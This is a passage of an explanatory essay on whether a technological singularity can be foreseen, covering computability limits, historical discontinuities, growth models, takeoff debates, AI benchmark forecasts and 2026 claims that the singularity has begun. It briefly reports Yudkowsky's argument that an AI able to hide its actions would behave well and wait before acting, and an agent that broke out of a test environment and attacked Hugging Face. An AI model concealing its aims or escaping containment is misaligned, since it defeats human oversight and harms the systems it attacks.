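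In another message in the same exchange, Hanson asked whether his forecasts for 2098 were no more accurate than an ancestor's would have been in 1898. He thought that relevant knowledge builds up gradually, and gave banking and art as examples. Clemmensen doubted that a superintelligence would have any use for banks. He said the only relevant thing people had learned since 1898 was that a singularity was very likely. Physics would have been a better example for Hanson than banking, because in 1898 nobody knew that signals can't travel faster than light.

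### Limits that apply to every mind

The physicist Michael Nielsen built his contribution to the 1998 discussion on limits of this kind. He thought Vinge's singularity required three hypotheses:

- **Dominant AI:** within a few decades, AI will dominate every area of life in which human superiority has mattered.
- **Incomprehensibility:** once that happens, nobody will be able to make predictions about what follows.
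- **Defeatism:** new technology will make possible anything that physics allows, so there is no point in trying to predict.

Nielsen considered the first highly questionable. The physicist Richard Feynman never ran for president, and very intelligent machines might likewise not want to run people's lives. They might also occupy a niche that people don't want.

He thought the other two were far too pessimistic. He argued that predicting something means giving some outcomes a higher probability than others, which doesn't require certainty. Before the 1996 American election, it was reasonable to give Bill Clinton a much higher chance of winning than Bob Dole. And even if everything physically possible becomes real, people don't yet know what is possible. In 1982 researchers proved that no device can copy an unknown quantum state, using only facts that physicists had known since the 1920s. Today's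 physics may well contain other unnoticed limits.

Some limits also come from computer science. Nielsen's example is Succinct Circuit Value, the problem of finding the output of an enormous circuit from a compact description of it. No ordinary computer can solve every case efficiently. Nielsen said the same of quantum computers, but no one has proved that yet.

These limits are the most secure predictions anyone has made about superintelligence, but they leave a great deal open. We can predict that no mind will send a message faster than light, but not what messages it will send. Computational limits constrain a machine even less, because they concern the hardest cases, and it may need to solve only easier ones or find an approximate answer. Nielsen admitted that his limits were "arguably not so interesting", and was unsure whether people could say much about future politics or economics.

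Another limit concerns foresight. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* cites the machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence, who argues that uncertainty builds up so quickly in complex systems that no intelligence can predict far ahead. This probably rules out a machine that plans centuries ahead in detail, but it limits a machine much less if it can adjust as it goes, just as a driver can reach the airport without foreseeing the traffic.

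### What computability theory proves

Some writers claim there is a mathematical proof that AI is unpredictable. The mathematics begins with Alan Turing, who proved in 1936 that no procedure can correctly determine for every program whether it will eventually stop. In 1953 Henry Rice generalised this to any property of what programs do, rather than how they are written, that some programs have and others lack. By Rice's theorem, no procedure can correctly determine for every program whether it has a given property of this kind.

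No test can correctly determine, for every program, whether it ever prints the word "attack". For any program P, one can write a new program that runs P with its output hidden and then prints "attack". The new program prints the word exactly when P stops, so a perfect test for the word would also reveal whether any program stops, which Turing proved no test can do.

The theorem concerns a test that works on *every* program, so it does not rule out learning whether a particular AI will ever do harm. A program whose only instruction is to print "hello", for example, will clearly never print "attack". Engineers have proved that particular programs behave correctly, and they can choose to use only programs with such proofs. The theorem also does not rule out a test that sometimes answers "don't know" or, in principle, one restricted to computers with a fixed amount of memory, though the latter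 could take far too long to be useful.

The theorem also applies to programs regardless of their intelligence, from those people wrote in the 1950s to any future superintelligence. Like Popper's argument, it therefore gives no reason to single out the singularity.

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy makes a more relevant argument about unpredictability, which he defines as our inability to predict precisely and consistently which actions a smarter system will take, even if we know its goals. He reasons that if people could make such predictions, they could make the same decisions as the system and would be just as intelligent, which contradicts the assumption that it is smarter. This is the Deep Blue argument again. It proves that forecasters will miss some of the system's actions, but it doesn't rule out predicting other actions or their results. Yampolskiy accepts that Deep Blue's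 developers could predict that it would try to win.

A particular AI is hard to predict in practice because researchers can't yet read its goals from its inner workings. Better methods might let them do so, and no theorem rules such methods out.

| Ground for prediction | What it lets a forecaster predict | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Known goal and known competence | That the agent will probably succeed | How it will succeed, and with what side effects |
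| Convergent subgoals | A tendency to keep options open, strongest where near-absolute power is within reach | How far an agent will go, and what it will do when options conflict |
| Track hypothesis | The general end state, if the winning values are known | Which values will win, and what satisfying them involves |
| Selection | That the strategies which spread fastest will dominate in the long run | The early years, and any world under a single controller |
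| Physics and computational complexity | Some things that no mind will ever do | What a mind will choose among everything else |
| Computability | That no single test will work for every program | Whether people can predict a particular program |

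## Whether a sudden break in progress can be seen coming

People who can't foresee life after a singularity might still see one approaching. Some past breaks in technological progress were visible in advance to anyone watching the right trend, and others surprised nearly everyone. Several forecasts about AI are now old enough to check.

### Jumps and changes of pace

A discontinuity is a jump above the earlier trend. Its size is measured by how many years of progress at the old rate would add up to the same jump. A trend break is a lasting change in the rate of progress, without a jump. Suppose a record stands at 600 and has been rising by 2 a year. The table compares two cases. In the first, a new machine takes the record to 800 in the next year, and then the old rate resumes. In the second, the rate rises to 20 a year and stays there.

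| Year | Old trend | Discontinuity | Trend break |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 600 | 600 | 600 |
| 1 | 602 | 800 | 620 |
| 11 | 622 | 820 | 820 |
| 20 | 640 | 838 | 1,000 |

The new machine delivers 100 years of progress in one year, which makes it a 99-year discontinuity. Anyone watching only the record learns of it after it is over. The trend break matters more in the end, but each year of it brings at most ten years' worth of progress at the old rate, so observers have time to notice it. With measurements only from years 0 and 11, nobody could tell the discontinuity from the trend break, a common problem with old data.

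### Ten jumps in the historical record

AI Impacts, a group that studies what to expect from advanced AI, looked for jumps in the history of technology to see how often they happen. It published the results in *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which it last revised substantially in 2020. The researchers started from inventions that seemed likely to have caused a jump, such as the cotton gin. For each, they chose a measure, such as pounds of cotton ginned per person per day, preferring measures with historical data. They extended each trend as a straight line or an exponential and calculated how many years early each new record arrived. They called a jump large if it was more than a hundred years, and robust if they judged the earlier trend clear enough for the jump to stand out.

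Of the 38 trends, 20 had at least one jump of ten years or more, and 12 had one that was both large and robust. Ten events caused all the large, robust jumps. The table combines the sizes of these jumps with the histories in *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020).

| Event | What jumped | Size in years | What came before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | Over 1,000 | Seven thousand years in which the record rose from 5 to 13 metres |
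| SS *Great Eastern*, 1850s | Size of ships | About 400 | Warships that were already growing at an accelerating rate |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 | Telegraphs on land |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 | The 1858 cable, which worked for about a month |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude | 227 | Guns that fired about one mile up, against its 25 |
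| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing the Atlantic | 351 | Sixteen years of aeroplanes with too little range |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Length of a bridge span | Over 100 | A new theory of bridge design |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power per unit of weight | About 7,000 | The discovery of fission and a huge wartime project |
| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of delivering a weapon across the Atlantic | About 500 | Rockets whose speed was rising faster than that of planes |
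| A ceramic superconductor, 1987 | Highest temperature of superconduction | 140 | A related material found a year earlier |

The missile is the best example of a predictable jump. An unpowered projectile has to travel at roughly 7,000 knots to cross the Atlantic, and the fastest plane in AI Impacts' data flew at 288. So the first missile with enough range was bound to break the speed record for crossing the Atlantic by a huge margin, and anyone following rockets could have predicted this. Planes had crossed a similar threshold in 1919, when they could first fly far enough to make the crossing. They had been getting faster for years, but until then their speed hadn't affected the record.

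No one could have predicted the telegraph from a chart of steamship speeds, but a newspaper reader would have known that engineers were trying to lay a cable. Nuclear weapons were harder to foresee because physicists had only recently discovered fission, the work was secret, and explosives had improved only about fourfold in the previous thousand years. The superconductor of 1987 surprised even physicists. It worked at over 90 kelvin, and they had thought their theory ruled out superconduction above about 30 kelvin.

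How far ahead of its time the *Great Eastern* appears depends on the curve fitted to earlier ships. Grace notes that British warships had been growing along a roughly hyperbolic curve, which would have reached infinite size in the late 1860s. By that curve, the ship was only 11 to 13 years early. It was also a commercial failure, and by many measures nobody built a larger ship for forty years.

Famous inventions often caused no jump in progress. Penicillin brought no sudden fall in deaths from syphilis, because earlier treatments were already reducing them. The best chess programs improved so smoothly between 1984 and 2018 that Grace considers a point four years ahead of the trend striking.

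About a third of the trends AI Impacts studied contained a large, robust jump, but that share doesn't apply to technologies in general, because AI Impacts deliberately looked where jumps seemed likely. It says its figures can serve only as a loose upper limit. In the discussion of *A prior for technological discontinuities*, which makes a separate estimate, a member of the AI Impacts team agrees that the AI Impacts study gives no evidence of how common jumps are overall.

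Even the upper limit depends on whether jumps are measured by how often they occur or by their share of progress. The average trend had a large, robust jump only about once in a thousand years, but such jumps accounted for 14 percent of all the progress in an average trend. The second figure is probably the better guide for AI, because it doesn't give a year of slow progress the same weight as a year of rapid progress.

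Grace also found that 15 of the trends had a sharp change in their rate of progress, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a jump. If that holds more generally, a jump is a warning that more fast progress may follow. She calls this a quick observation that needs checking, and there are exceptions. For example, nobody built anything taller than the Egyptian pyramids for nearly four thousand years.

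### Hanson's growth modes

Robin Hanson looks for breaks in the whole economy instead of in single technologies. Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, describes two million years of world output as a few eras of steady exponential growth, with a switch to a much faster rate between them. He gave simpler figures ten years later in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*:

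| Era | Time for output to double | Speed-up over the previous era |
|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 250,000 years | |
| Farming | 900 years | About 250 times |
| Industry | 15 years | 60 times |

If another switch of the same kind occurred, the 15-year doubling time would shrink by a factor of between 60 and 250, to between three weeks and three months. Hanson's article says a week to a month, which fits the doubling time of about six years that he had estimated for the industrial era in the earlier paper. He thinks the most likely cause is machines able to replace human labour, since wages make up about two-thirds of income in rich countries and no improvement confined to a small sector could have such an effect.

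He dates the switch by counting doublings. By his figures, the economy doubled nine times under foraging, seven under farming and, by 2008, ten under industry, so a new era already looked overdue. If he counted the growth of animal brains as an earlier era, with 16 doublings, the switch would come around 2075.

Hanson tested the method by giving it only the data up to 1900. One version of his model predicted that output would grow 35-fold in the twentieth century, close to the actual 37-fold. The version he preferred predicted only 22-fold, because it put the full arrival of industrial growth in 2060 instead of 2020. He concluded that the model estimates growth rates better than dates. But growth since then has also been slower than the model's estimates. His preferred version predicts that the economy will approach a doubling time of 6.3 years, or growth of about 12 percent a year, whereas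 world output still grows by only a few percent.

Three eras contain only two switches, and speed-ups as different as 250-fold and 60-fold are weak evidence about a third. The data are also poor. Most estimates of early output come from guesses about population, so we can't be sure that growth within each era was steady. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity*, Ben Garfinkel suspects that growth before modern times was irregular, with a rough upper limit, rather than a series of clean exponentials.

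David Roodman, whose model of world output is hyperbolic, concedes in the discussion of Garfinkel's review that growth may well speed up in episodes. When he fitted his model to data up to 1700, it gave only about a one in ten chance of output as high as that of 1820. But he points out that Hanson's pattern still leads to a singularity. If each era is a hundred times faster than the last and contains a similar number of doublings, the era after next would begin soon after the next one, and output would then double in hours or less.

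Hanson became more cautious. In the May 2000 text of his paper, he wrote that it "seems hard to escape the conclusion" that a dramatic change is likely within a century. In the abstract of a later version, Hanson (2000), he wrote that the pattern only "weakly suggests" that a new era might appear. The weaker wording is about right. The two switches show that growth can accelerate enormously, which people might doubt after steady growth since 1950, but we can't tell from them when it will happen again.

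### Christiano and Yudkowsky on takeoff

In 2018 Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed a way to tell a slow takeoff from a fast one. A takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. A four-year doubling means growth of about 19 percent a year, which would be unmistakable, so everyone would get years of warning in a slow takeoff. Christiano put the probability of a slow takeoff at about 70 percent.

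In *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020), AI Impacts applied a general form of the test to the past, checking whether output had ever doubled in some number of years without first having doubled in four times as many. In the one clear case it found, output doubled between 4000 and 3000 BC but had never before doubled in as little as 4,000 years. Another probable case covers the six thousand years before that, when farming began. The industrial revolution was not such a case, so it was a slow takeoff by Christiano's definition.

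He argues that before anyone builds an incredibly powerful AI, somebody will build a slightly worse one that is already valuable enough to transform the economy. Developers work hard to make AI useful, and measures that people work hard to improve tend to improve smoothly. AI Impacts' data somewhat support his argument. Trends in single features of products, such as the size of a ship, had an average of 4.6 jumps each, while trends closer to a product's overall performance had 0.3, though there were only six trends of the second kind.

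Eliezer Yudkowsky accepts that a breakthrough will always have a slightly worse predecessor, but denies that the predecessor's effect must be only slightly smaller. The Wright brothers built prototypes before their first aeroplane, but these were not planes that flew 80 percent more slowly. Chimpanzees have most of the biological machinery of the human brain but far less than a tenth of the human effect on the world. AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, used mostly familiar techniques but still broke the trend in how well computers played.

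Christiano answers the chimpanzee example by saying that evolution did not select chimpanzees for usefulness, whereas engineers try to make AI useful. Yudkowsky replies that evolution is still evidence about which designs are possible. He argues that a fairly small set of changes to an ape's brain made it capable in a great many areas at once, and that AI researchers might find a similar change.

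Yudkowsky gives other reasons for expecting little warning:

- Regulation and habit may keep AI out of most of the economy. Scientists could already design a vaccine in a day, he says, and the remaining time goes on bureaucracy. Output might therefore stay on trend until an AI was powerful enough to get round such obstacles.
- An AI that could hide 95 percent of what it was doing would have reason to behave well and wait. One that could hide everything would have reason to act. A small gain in ability could then cause an abrupt change in behaviour.
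- An AI that improved its own design could go through many versions before anyone outside the company heard about the first.

The argument about regulation also makes Christiano's test hard to use as a warning. If Yudkowsky is right, world output would grow normally until the end, so normal growth today is no evidence against him. It is also only weak evidence for him, because nobody expects the four-year doubling to have started yet.

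A calculation in the discussion of *A slow takeoff might still look fast* implies that smooth progress in AI could fail the test even without these complications. Suppose AI can do everything people do, human output stays at 100, and AI output triples every year. World output first doubles within a year when AI output goes from 100 to 300, taking the total from 200 to 400. In the four years before, the total has risen from about 101 to 200. With a little ordinary growth added, that is a complete doubling, so the takeoff counts as slow. If AI output instead grows tenfold a year, the first one-year doubling comes when AI output goes from 12.5 to 125, taking the total from 112.5 to 225. In the previous four years, the total has risen by only 12.5 percent. The takeoff counts as fast even though AI output grew smoothly, and people watching world output would have seen almost no sign of it unless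 they had measured the AI sector separately while it was still tiny.

### A wager on the Mathematical Olympiad

Christiano and Yudkowsky had trouble finding a prediction about the next few years that they disagreed on, but in November 2021 they found one about the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest of six very hard problems for school students. Christiano set out the terms early in 2022 in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. He gave an 8 percent chance that an AI would win gold by 2025, and a 4 percent chance that one would solve the hardest problem in any year from 2022 on. Yudkowsky put the chance of gold at 16 percent or more. Christiano had put it at less than 4 percent before he looked at the problems and the medal thresholds, according to his explanation quoted on the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*.

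In July 2025 Google DeepMind and OpenAI both announced gold-level scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad. *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (Axios, 2025) reports that only Google had formally entered and that the organisers certified its result. OpenAI tested its model separately. In the announcement quoted in *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal*, OpenAI said it had followed the contestants' rules, with two sessions of four and a half hours and no tools or internet access.

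| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Chance of AI gold by 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | November 2021 | At least 16% |
| Christiano | November 2021 | 8% |
| Users of the forecasting site Metaculus | November 2021 | About 8% |
| AI experts in a Forecasting Research Institute tournament | 2022 | 8.6% |
| Superforecasters in the same tournament | 2022 | 2.3% |

Yudkowsky's forecast was the most accurate, though he gave only a minimum, and the superforecasters' was the least accurate. Metaculus users' median forecast for the date of the achievement had been 2039.

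Christiano had agreed in advance that Yudkowsky would get one "bit" of credit if he won, because Yudkowsky had given the result at least twice the probability that Christiano had. Someone who had thought the two equally likely to be right should now favour Yudkowsky by about two to one, which is a modest change. Christiano's other prediction, about the hardest problem, held up. In 2025 both companies' models failed the sixth problem, which was the hardest. A Google system had solved the sixth problem in 2024, but it failed the third, which was the hardest that year under Christiano's rules.

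AI models' gold-medal result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is better evidence of how fast AI is improving than of whether it improves in jumps. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the five problems the models solved were no harder than ones AI could already solve, while the sixth was much harder than anything AI had solved. Five correct answers were just enough for gold. So progress could have been smooth, though faster than nearly everyone expected, and still made a sudden headline when it reached the medal threshold.

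### Abilities that seemed to come from nowhere

Language models once seemed to offer direct evidence of unpredictable jumps. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) collected tasks on which small models did no better than chance and larger ones suddenly did well. GPT-3, for example, could hardly add three-digit numbers until it reached about 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. The paper called an ability emergent if smaller models lacked it and larger ones had it, so that nobody could predict it just by extending the trend in the smaller models' scores.

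Schaeffer and colleagues replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that most of these jumps came from the way researchers marked the answers. Suppose an answer has ten parts and counts as correct only if all ten are right. If a model gets each part right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability p^10:

| Chance of getting each part right | Chance of getting the whole answer right |
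|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

The left column improves gradually, while the right column stays near zero and then rises sharply. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave partial credit on arithmetic problems, the jumps mostly turned into smooth curves. The same researchers also created apparent jumps in image-recognition models by marking them more harshly. Wei and colleagues had already mentioned all-or-nothing marking as a possible cause, but didn't think it explained everything.

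The jump is still real for anyone who needs correct sums, because a calculator that gets nine digits out of ten right is useless. The reply shows that people could have predicted many of the jumps if they had known beforehand which gradual measure to track.

Researchers have made some progress in predicting what larger models will be able to do. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) says that OpenAI predicted how well GPT-4 would do on a set of programming problems from models trained with at most a thousandth of the computing power. OpenAI failed to predict other results, such as GPT-4's sudden success on a task where larger models had been doing steadily worse. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) combined the scores of dozens of public models and found that several supposedly emergent abilities followed smooth S-shaped curves, which could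 be extrapolated from weaker models.

Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, gave small models extra training on a task to see whether the ability was about to appear in larger models. In the best cases, this worked for models trained with up to four times as much computing power. Epoch AI has estimated that the computing power used to train leading models grew four- to fivefold a year, so the method gives less than a year's notice. It also works only for tasks that somebody has thought to test.

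### Breaks since 2024

The clearest recent break was identified long after it began. Epoch AI found that the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks, rose about 90 percent faster after April 2024 than before. The new pace was about 15 points a year, which implies an old pace of about 8. Because the growth rate changed without a jump in level, the best model would have been less than 4 points above the old trend after six months. Epoch AI's analysis used data up to December 2025, some twenty months after the change.

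A forecast based on the old pace would have put the best score in September 2026 at around 150, well below the 167 that GPT-6 Astra scored. GPT-5 had already reached that forecast level in August 2025. The acceleration started a few months before OpenAI released the first of its "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Many researchers expected that approach to help, but that expectation was much less specific than a forecast that the overall pace would nearly double in 2024.

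ARC-AGI-3 looked much more like a jump. This test, from the ARC Prize Foundation, puts a model in unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions, and people can solve all of them. When it came out in March 2026, the best leading model scored 0.50 percent, on the foundation's revised figures. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16 percent in July. On 3 September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent on the Standard harness, the supporting software that the foundation uses for like-for-like comparisons. (It scored 99.9 percent the same day on a harness with memory-management features that OpenAI had designed, which is a difference in equipment and not a further gain.)

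By AI Impacts' method, this can't count as a robust discontinuity, because the test had no earlier trend to compare it with. It may not have been an abrupt change in ability either. Treated as chances of success, the scores of 0.50, 30.16 and 62.7 percent are odds of about 1 to 199, 1 to 2.3 and 1.7 to 1. Those odds roughly tripled every month, both from March to July and from July to September. Three scores from two companies can't establish a law, and the foundation's scoring is more complicated than a simple chance of success. But the ECI also kept rising at about its usual pace during those months.

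In March, forecasters could extrapolate almost nothing from the scores themselves. The history of the first ARC-AGI test was a better clue. Leading models took four years to go from 0 to about 5 percent, and then OpenAI's o3 reached 76 percent within months, in December 2024. Forecasters who remembered this had reason to expect that scores near zero wouldn't last, but no basis for predicting the month when they would rise.

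Experts and superforecasters have generally underestimated AI's progress on tests. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute compared its panel's forecasts with recent results and concluded that benchmark performance suggests its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. The superforecasters' 2.3 percent forecast for the Olympiad was also too low. These errors don't show that the same people are too cautious about AI's effects on the economy, which depend on much besides test scores.

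### The dated forecasts

I. J. Good's forecast of an ultraintelligent machine by the end of the twentieth century did not come true. In 2000, computers could beat the world champion at chess but fell far short of people at most intellectual work, and even GPT-6 Astra fails at some of it. Good said only that the machine was more likely than not to be built by then, so one miss doesn't prove his judgement was bad, but he was at least 25 years too early.

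In a 1993 paper, Vernor Vinge predicted that greater-than-human intelligence would arrive between 2005 and 2030. He was right that it would not arrive before 2005, and just over four years of his range remain. The paper's abstract contains a bolder prediction, that people would have the technological means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. That period ended in 2023, and no superhuman intelligence had been created.

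Vinge also listed signs to watch for. As the singularity approached, machines would take over increasingly high-level work, and radical ideas would become commonplace ever faster. If no singularity was coming, improvement in hardware might begin to level off in the early 2000s because nobody could automate the design work. Computing power has kept growing enormously, and AI now writes much of the code at the companies that develop it, so the signs so far fit his prediction. But he thought the event that set off the runaway would probably be unexpected, perhaps even to the researchers who caused it.

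Neither of Ray Kurzweil's two predicted dates has arrived yet. In 1999 he predicted that machines would match human intelligence by 2029, and in 2002 he bet the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor $20,000 that by then a computer would pass the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for human in conversation. In a 2025 study by Jones and Bergen, judges who talked to GPT-4.5 and a person for five minutes took the model for the human 73 percent of the time. The bet requires a much harder test, with interviews lasting hours.

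Current forecasts fall on both sides of 2029. In July 2026, Metaculus users expected a "weakly general" AI in August 2028 and the first fully general system in October 2032. Using a more demanding definition, the Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave a median date of 2050, assuming such a system arrives this century.

Kurzweil dates the singularity itself to 2045 because he expected the machine intelligence created that year to be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence in 2005, when he was writing. Growth in computing has kept his forecast plausible, but computing power is only part of what he predicted. Machines could reach that level by 2045 without transforming human life, or they could transform it well before then.

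## Whether people living through a singularity would know it

In 2025 and 2026, several people who build AI announced that the singularity had begun. Critics who had seen the same AI models replied that it hadn't. The two groups disagree partly about what "singularity" means and partly about what anyone could observe during one.

### The announcements

OpenAI's chief executive, Altman (2025), wrote in *The Gentle Singularity*, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." He added that humanity was close to building digital superintelligence and that the world was so far much less weird than he would have expected. In *Past the event horizon*, Kahn (2025) takes Altman's "event horizon" to be the point at which AI begins to improve itself. On that reading, an intelligence explosion had begun, though a slow one. Altman doesn't seem to have meant a limit on prediction.

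In January 2026 Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, declared that "we have entered the Singularity". He too compared it to an event horizon, but meant a point of no return. LaPresse (2026) summarises his view as an irreversible moment when AI accelerates exponentially and surpasses human intelligence, which combines the superintelligence claim with a loose form of verticality. In February he called a new social network for AI agents the beginning of the singularity (Ma, 2026, *Elon Musk warns a new social network where AI agents talk*), which is hard to reconcile with his claim that we had already entered it in January. In 2024 Musk had predicted that artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people in every area, would arrive in 2025, and he then moved the date to 2026 (Electrek, 2026).

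Altman repeated his claim on a podcast in July 2026, saying "We are now, like, in the singularity." News reports interpreted the remark differently. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, defines the singularity as the threshold where AI surpasses humans, while Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) defines it as the moment machines begin to accelerate their own evolution. Altman may well be right under the Axios definition, since AI already does some of the work of improving AI, although Axios also reports that people still choose the research goals, check the results and oversee the computers. He is wrong under the other definition, unless surpassing humans at some things is enough. Demis Hassabis, who founded Google DeepMind, claimed more modestly that we are "standing in the foothills of the singularity".

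Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told economists and bankers at an International Monetary Fund meeting in October that the singularity was here. In the published text (Clark, 2026, *Import AI 477*), he describes it as AI speeding up science and technology until people find it hard to keep up. As evidence, he cites AI's contributions to old mathematical problems, viruses that researchers designed with AI, and laboratory equipment that AI can run.

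Clark also quotes Vinge's statement that the singularity is a point where "our models must be discarded". But he then forecasts faster innovation, new industries and quicker progress in batteries, which he could hardly do without his models. His claim is closer to Kurzweil's accelerating change than to Vinge's limit on prediction. He acknowledges that he both writes about AI progress and helps cause it.

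*The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (Tabarrok, 2026) quotes a September post in which the theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposes a test. He imagines sending the past few weeks' news back twenty years and asks whether his earlier self would have seen it as the beginning of an AI singularity. He answers "yes, absolutely". He calls the singularity "wildly unevenly distributed" because he still unloads the dishwasher but doesn't expect anyone to need him to prove a theorem again.

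*Singulari-ya* (Alvy, 2026) reports that in late November Aaronson said the past week had looked and felt much as he had always imagined the start of the singularity. *We Are Already Entering the Singularity* (Bauschard, 2026) lists what happened in those six days. An Anthropic mathematician working with Claude released a claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture with consequences for the distribution of prime numbers. Anthropic and OpenAI posted rival proofs of a 47-year-old conjecture about computation five hours apart. A historian used GPT-6 Astra to identify the likely artist of an anonymous 1808 sketchbook in 22 minutes.

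### The replies

The AI researcher Gary Marcus complains that none of the executives has defined "singularity". In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, he tries several definitions and finds that AI meets none of them. One is growth beyond human control, but people can still switch the machines off. Another, from Kurzweil, is people merging with AI through brain implants, which hasn't happened. A third is Good's ultraintelligent machine, and AI falls far short of it. Of ten tasks that Marcus had listed for a bet, he counts no more than two that AI can do.

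His point about Good's definition is strong, because the definition requires a machine to surpass people at *all* intellectual activities, and even a run of famous proofs doesn't satisfy that. His point about control is weaker. He also says that greed keeps companies from switching anything off, and if nobody is willing to use the switch, people have less control than he suggests.

Brian Jackson, an analyst whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed, also looks for a loss of control. In July 2026 an agent running on OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. Jackson says that the agent was pursuing a task people had given it, and that OpenAI could still shut it down. But none of Bostrom's three claims requires people to lose control, because a superintelligence could do whatever its makers told it.

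The economist John Quiggin was more interested in how far the machines' effects spread than in what the machines can do. His reply, *The Singularity has been postponed* (Quiggin, 2026), reprints *Singularity draft review* (John Q, 2005), his review of Kurzweil's book. The new subtitle compares superhuman AI to fusion power, always 20 years away, but the review is mainly about economics. Quiggin noted that the book had taken six weeks to reach him from the United States, about as long as a steamship would have taken to bring one to his great-grandfather, while anyone with an internet connection could download shelves of books in minutes. In his view, people whose lives centred on computers felt that progress was faster than ever, while in much of the rest of the economy it had become very slow.

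Aaronson's dishwasher and Quiggin's parcel illustrate the same unevenness, but Aaronson thinks a singularity can begin in one field, while Quiggin wants to see it spread to others before calling it a singularity.

### A horizon nobody crosses

Nobody can be past their own prediction horizon, because it moves forward as time passes. Suppose a forecaster in 2026 can make useful predictions up to 2036. When 2036 comes, the forecaster may be able to predict as far as 2046, or only as far as 2039 if change has sped up, but can always predict some of the future. Anyone who defines the singularity as the limit of prediction can therefore never truthfully say "we are in it". Michael Lorrey's 1998 objection to Vinge rested on the same point.

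People may be limited by the concepts they have as well as the facts they know, and the futurist Alexander Chislenko's phrase "concept horizon" fits a limit of concepts. People in 1900 had no concept of software, so they couldn't have asked how quickly it would improve. Their great-grandchildren grew up with the concept and didn't feel that they had crossed a horizon. Such a horizon also moves as people acquire new concepts.

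People could notice, though, that they can't predict as far ahead as they used to. A company that used to plan five years ahead might find its plans out of date within one. AI forecasts showed some signs of this in late 2026. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, a survey of forecasters who had just revised their dates, Mowshowitz thinks superintelligence could well arrive in 2027 but tells readers to be ready for it not to. He points out that a small change in how fast progress accelerates can greatly change when things happen. But a wide range of dates is still a forecast, and uncertainty about AI doesn't prevent useful forecasts about other things.

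Aaronson's test avoids the moving horizon by fixing the observer in 2006, so people can't raise the standard each time a machine meets it. But the news favors unusual events. If the parcel to 2006 also contained the wage and growth statistics for 2026, the earlier Aaronson might be less sure. Other periods could also pass the test. A reader in 1925 who received the newspapers of August 1945, with reports of a bomb that could destroy a city, would probably have been just as astonished. Passing the test shows that the past twenty years were extraordinary by the standards of 2006, which isn't enough to make them a singularity.

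### Inside and outside an explosion

An explosion would also last longer for the minds inside it than for people outside. In Solomonoff's speed explosion, computers design each new generation of computers, and their speed becomes infinite within four years by an outside clock. But each generation runs faster than the last, so every doubling takes two years of the computers' own time. By their clocks, speed grows exponentially and never becomes infinite. After ten doublings, twenty years have passed for the computers and just under four outside.

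So the same event is a finite-time singularity for one party and steady growth for the other. Marcus Hutter pointed out that participants would notice nothing unusual if their whole world sped up with them. He thought that observers who stayed at human speed would see more and more activity that they couldn't follow. They might not recognise it as intelligent, since perfectly compressed information looks like random noise.

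A mild version of the observers' problem has already appeared in mathematics, where a computer can confirm that a proof is valid long before any person understands why. Mowshowitz, in *AI #196*, treats the proof of the Riemann hypothesis as established, though Bauschard calls it "claimed". Mowshowitz reports that the first version ran to 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step, and that Anthropic used Claude to cut it to 76,000. At one line a second, a person would need about 200 days without sleep to read the first version and 21 hours to read the second.

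Most people today are observers in Hutter's sense, but AI researchers are partly participants. Clark says Anthropic's researchers now write almost ten times as much code as they did in the company's first four years. They see the change in their daily work, while a bus driver may see little of it. Two people could honestly disagree about whether a singularity has begun because they work in different parts of the economy.

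People could live through a singularity without noticing it if Damien Sullivan was right that companies already exceed any single mind. Markets are a similar case, because a price can reflect more information than any trader has. If "superhuman" means able to do what no individual can, the singularity happened long ago.

A defender of Vinge can reply that a company relies on human brains, which nobody can copy or speed up, so it can't set off a runaway increase in intelligence. This is a good reply, but it means the sign of a singularity would have to be a change in the pace of progress, or in how much of the work people still do, rather than just an achievement beyond any single person.

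### Signs that would decide it

Some of the signs Vinge listed in 1993 are of this kind. He expected machines to take over higher-level jobs, leaving truly productive work to an ever smaller elite and finally bringing technological unemployment. He also thought radical ideas were spreading faster. When he began writing science fiction in the 1960s, an idea could take decades to reach the general culture, but by 1993 he thought it took about eighteen months.

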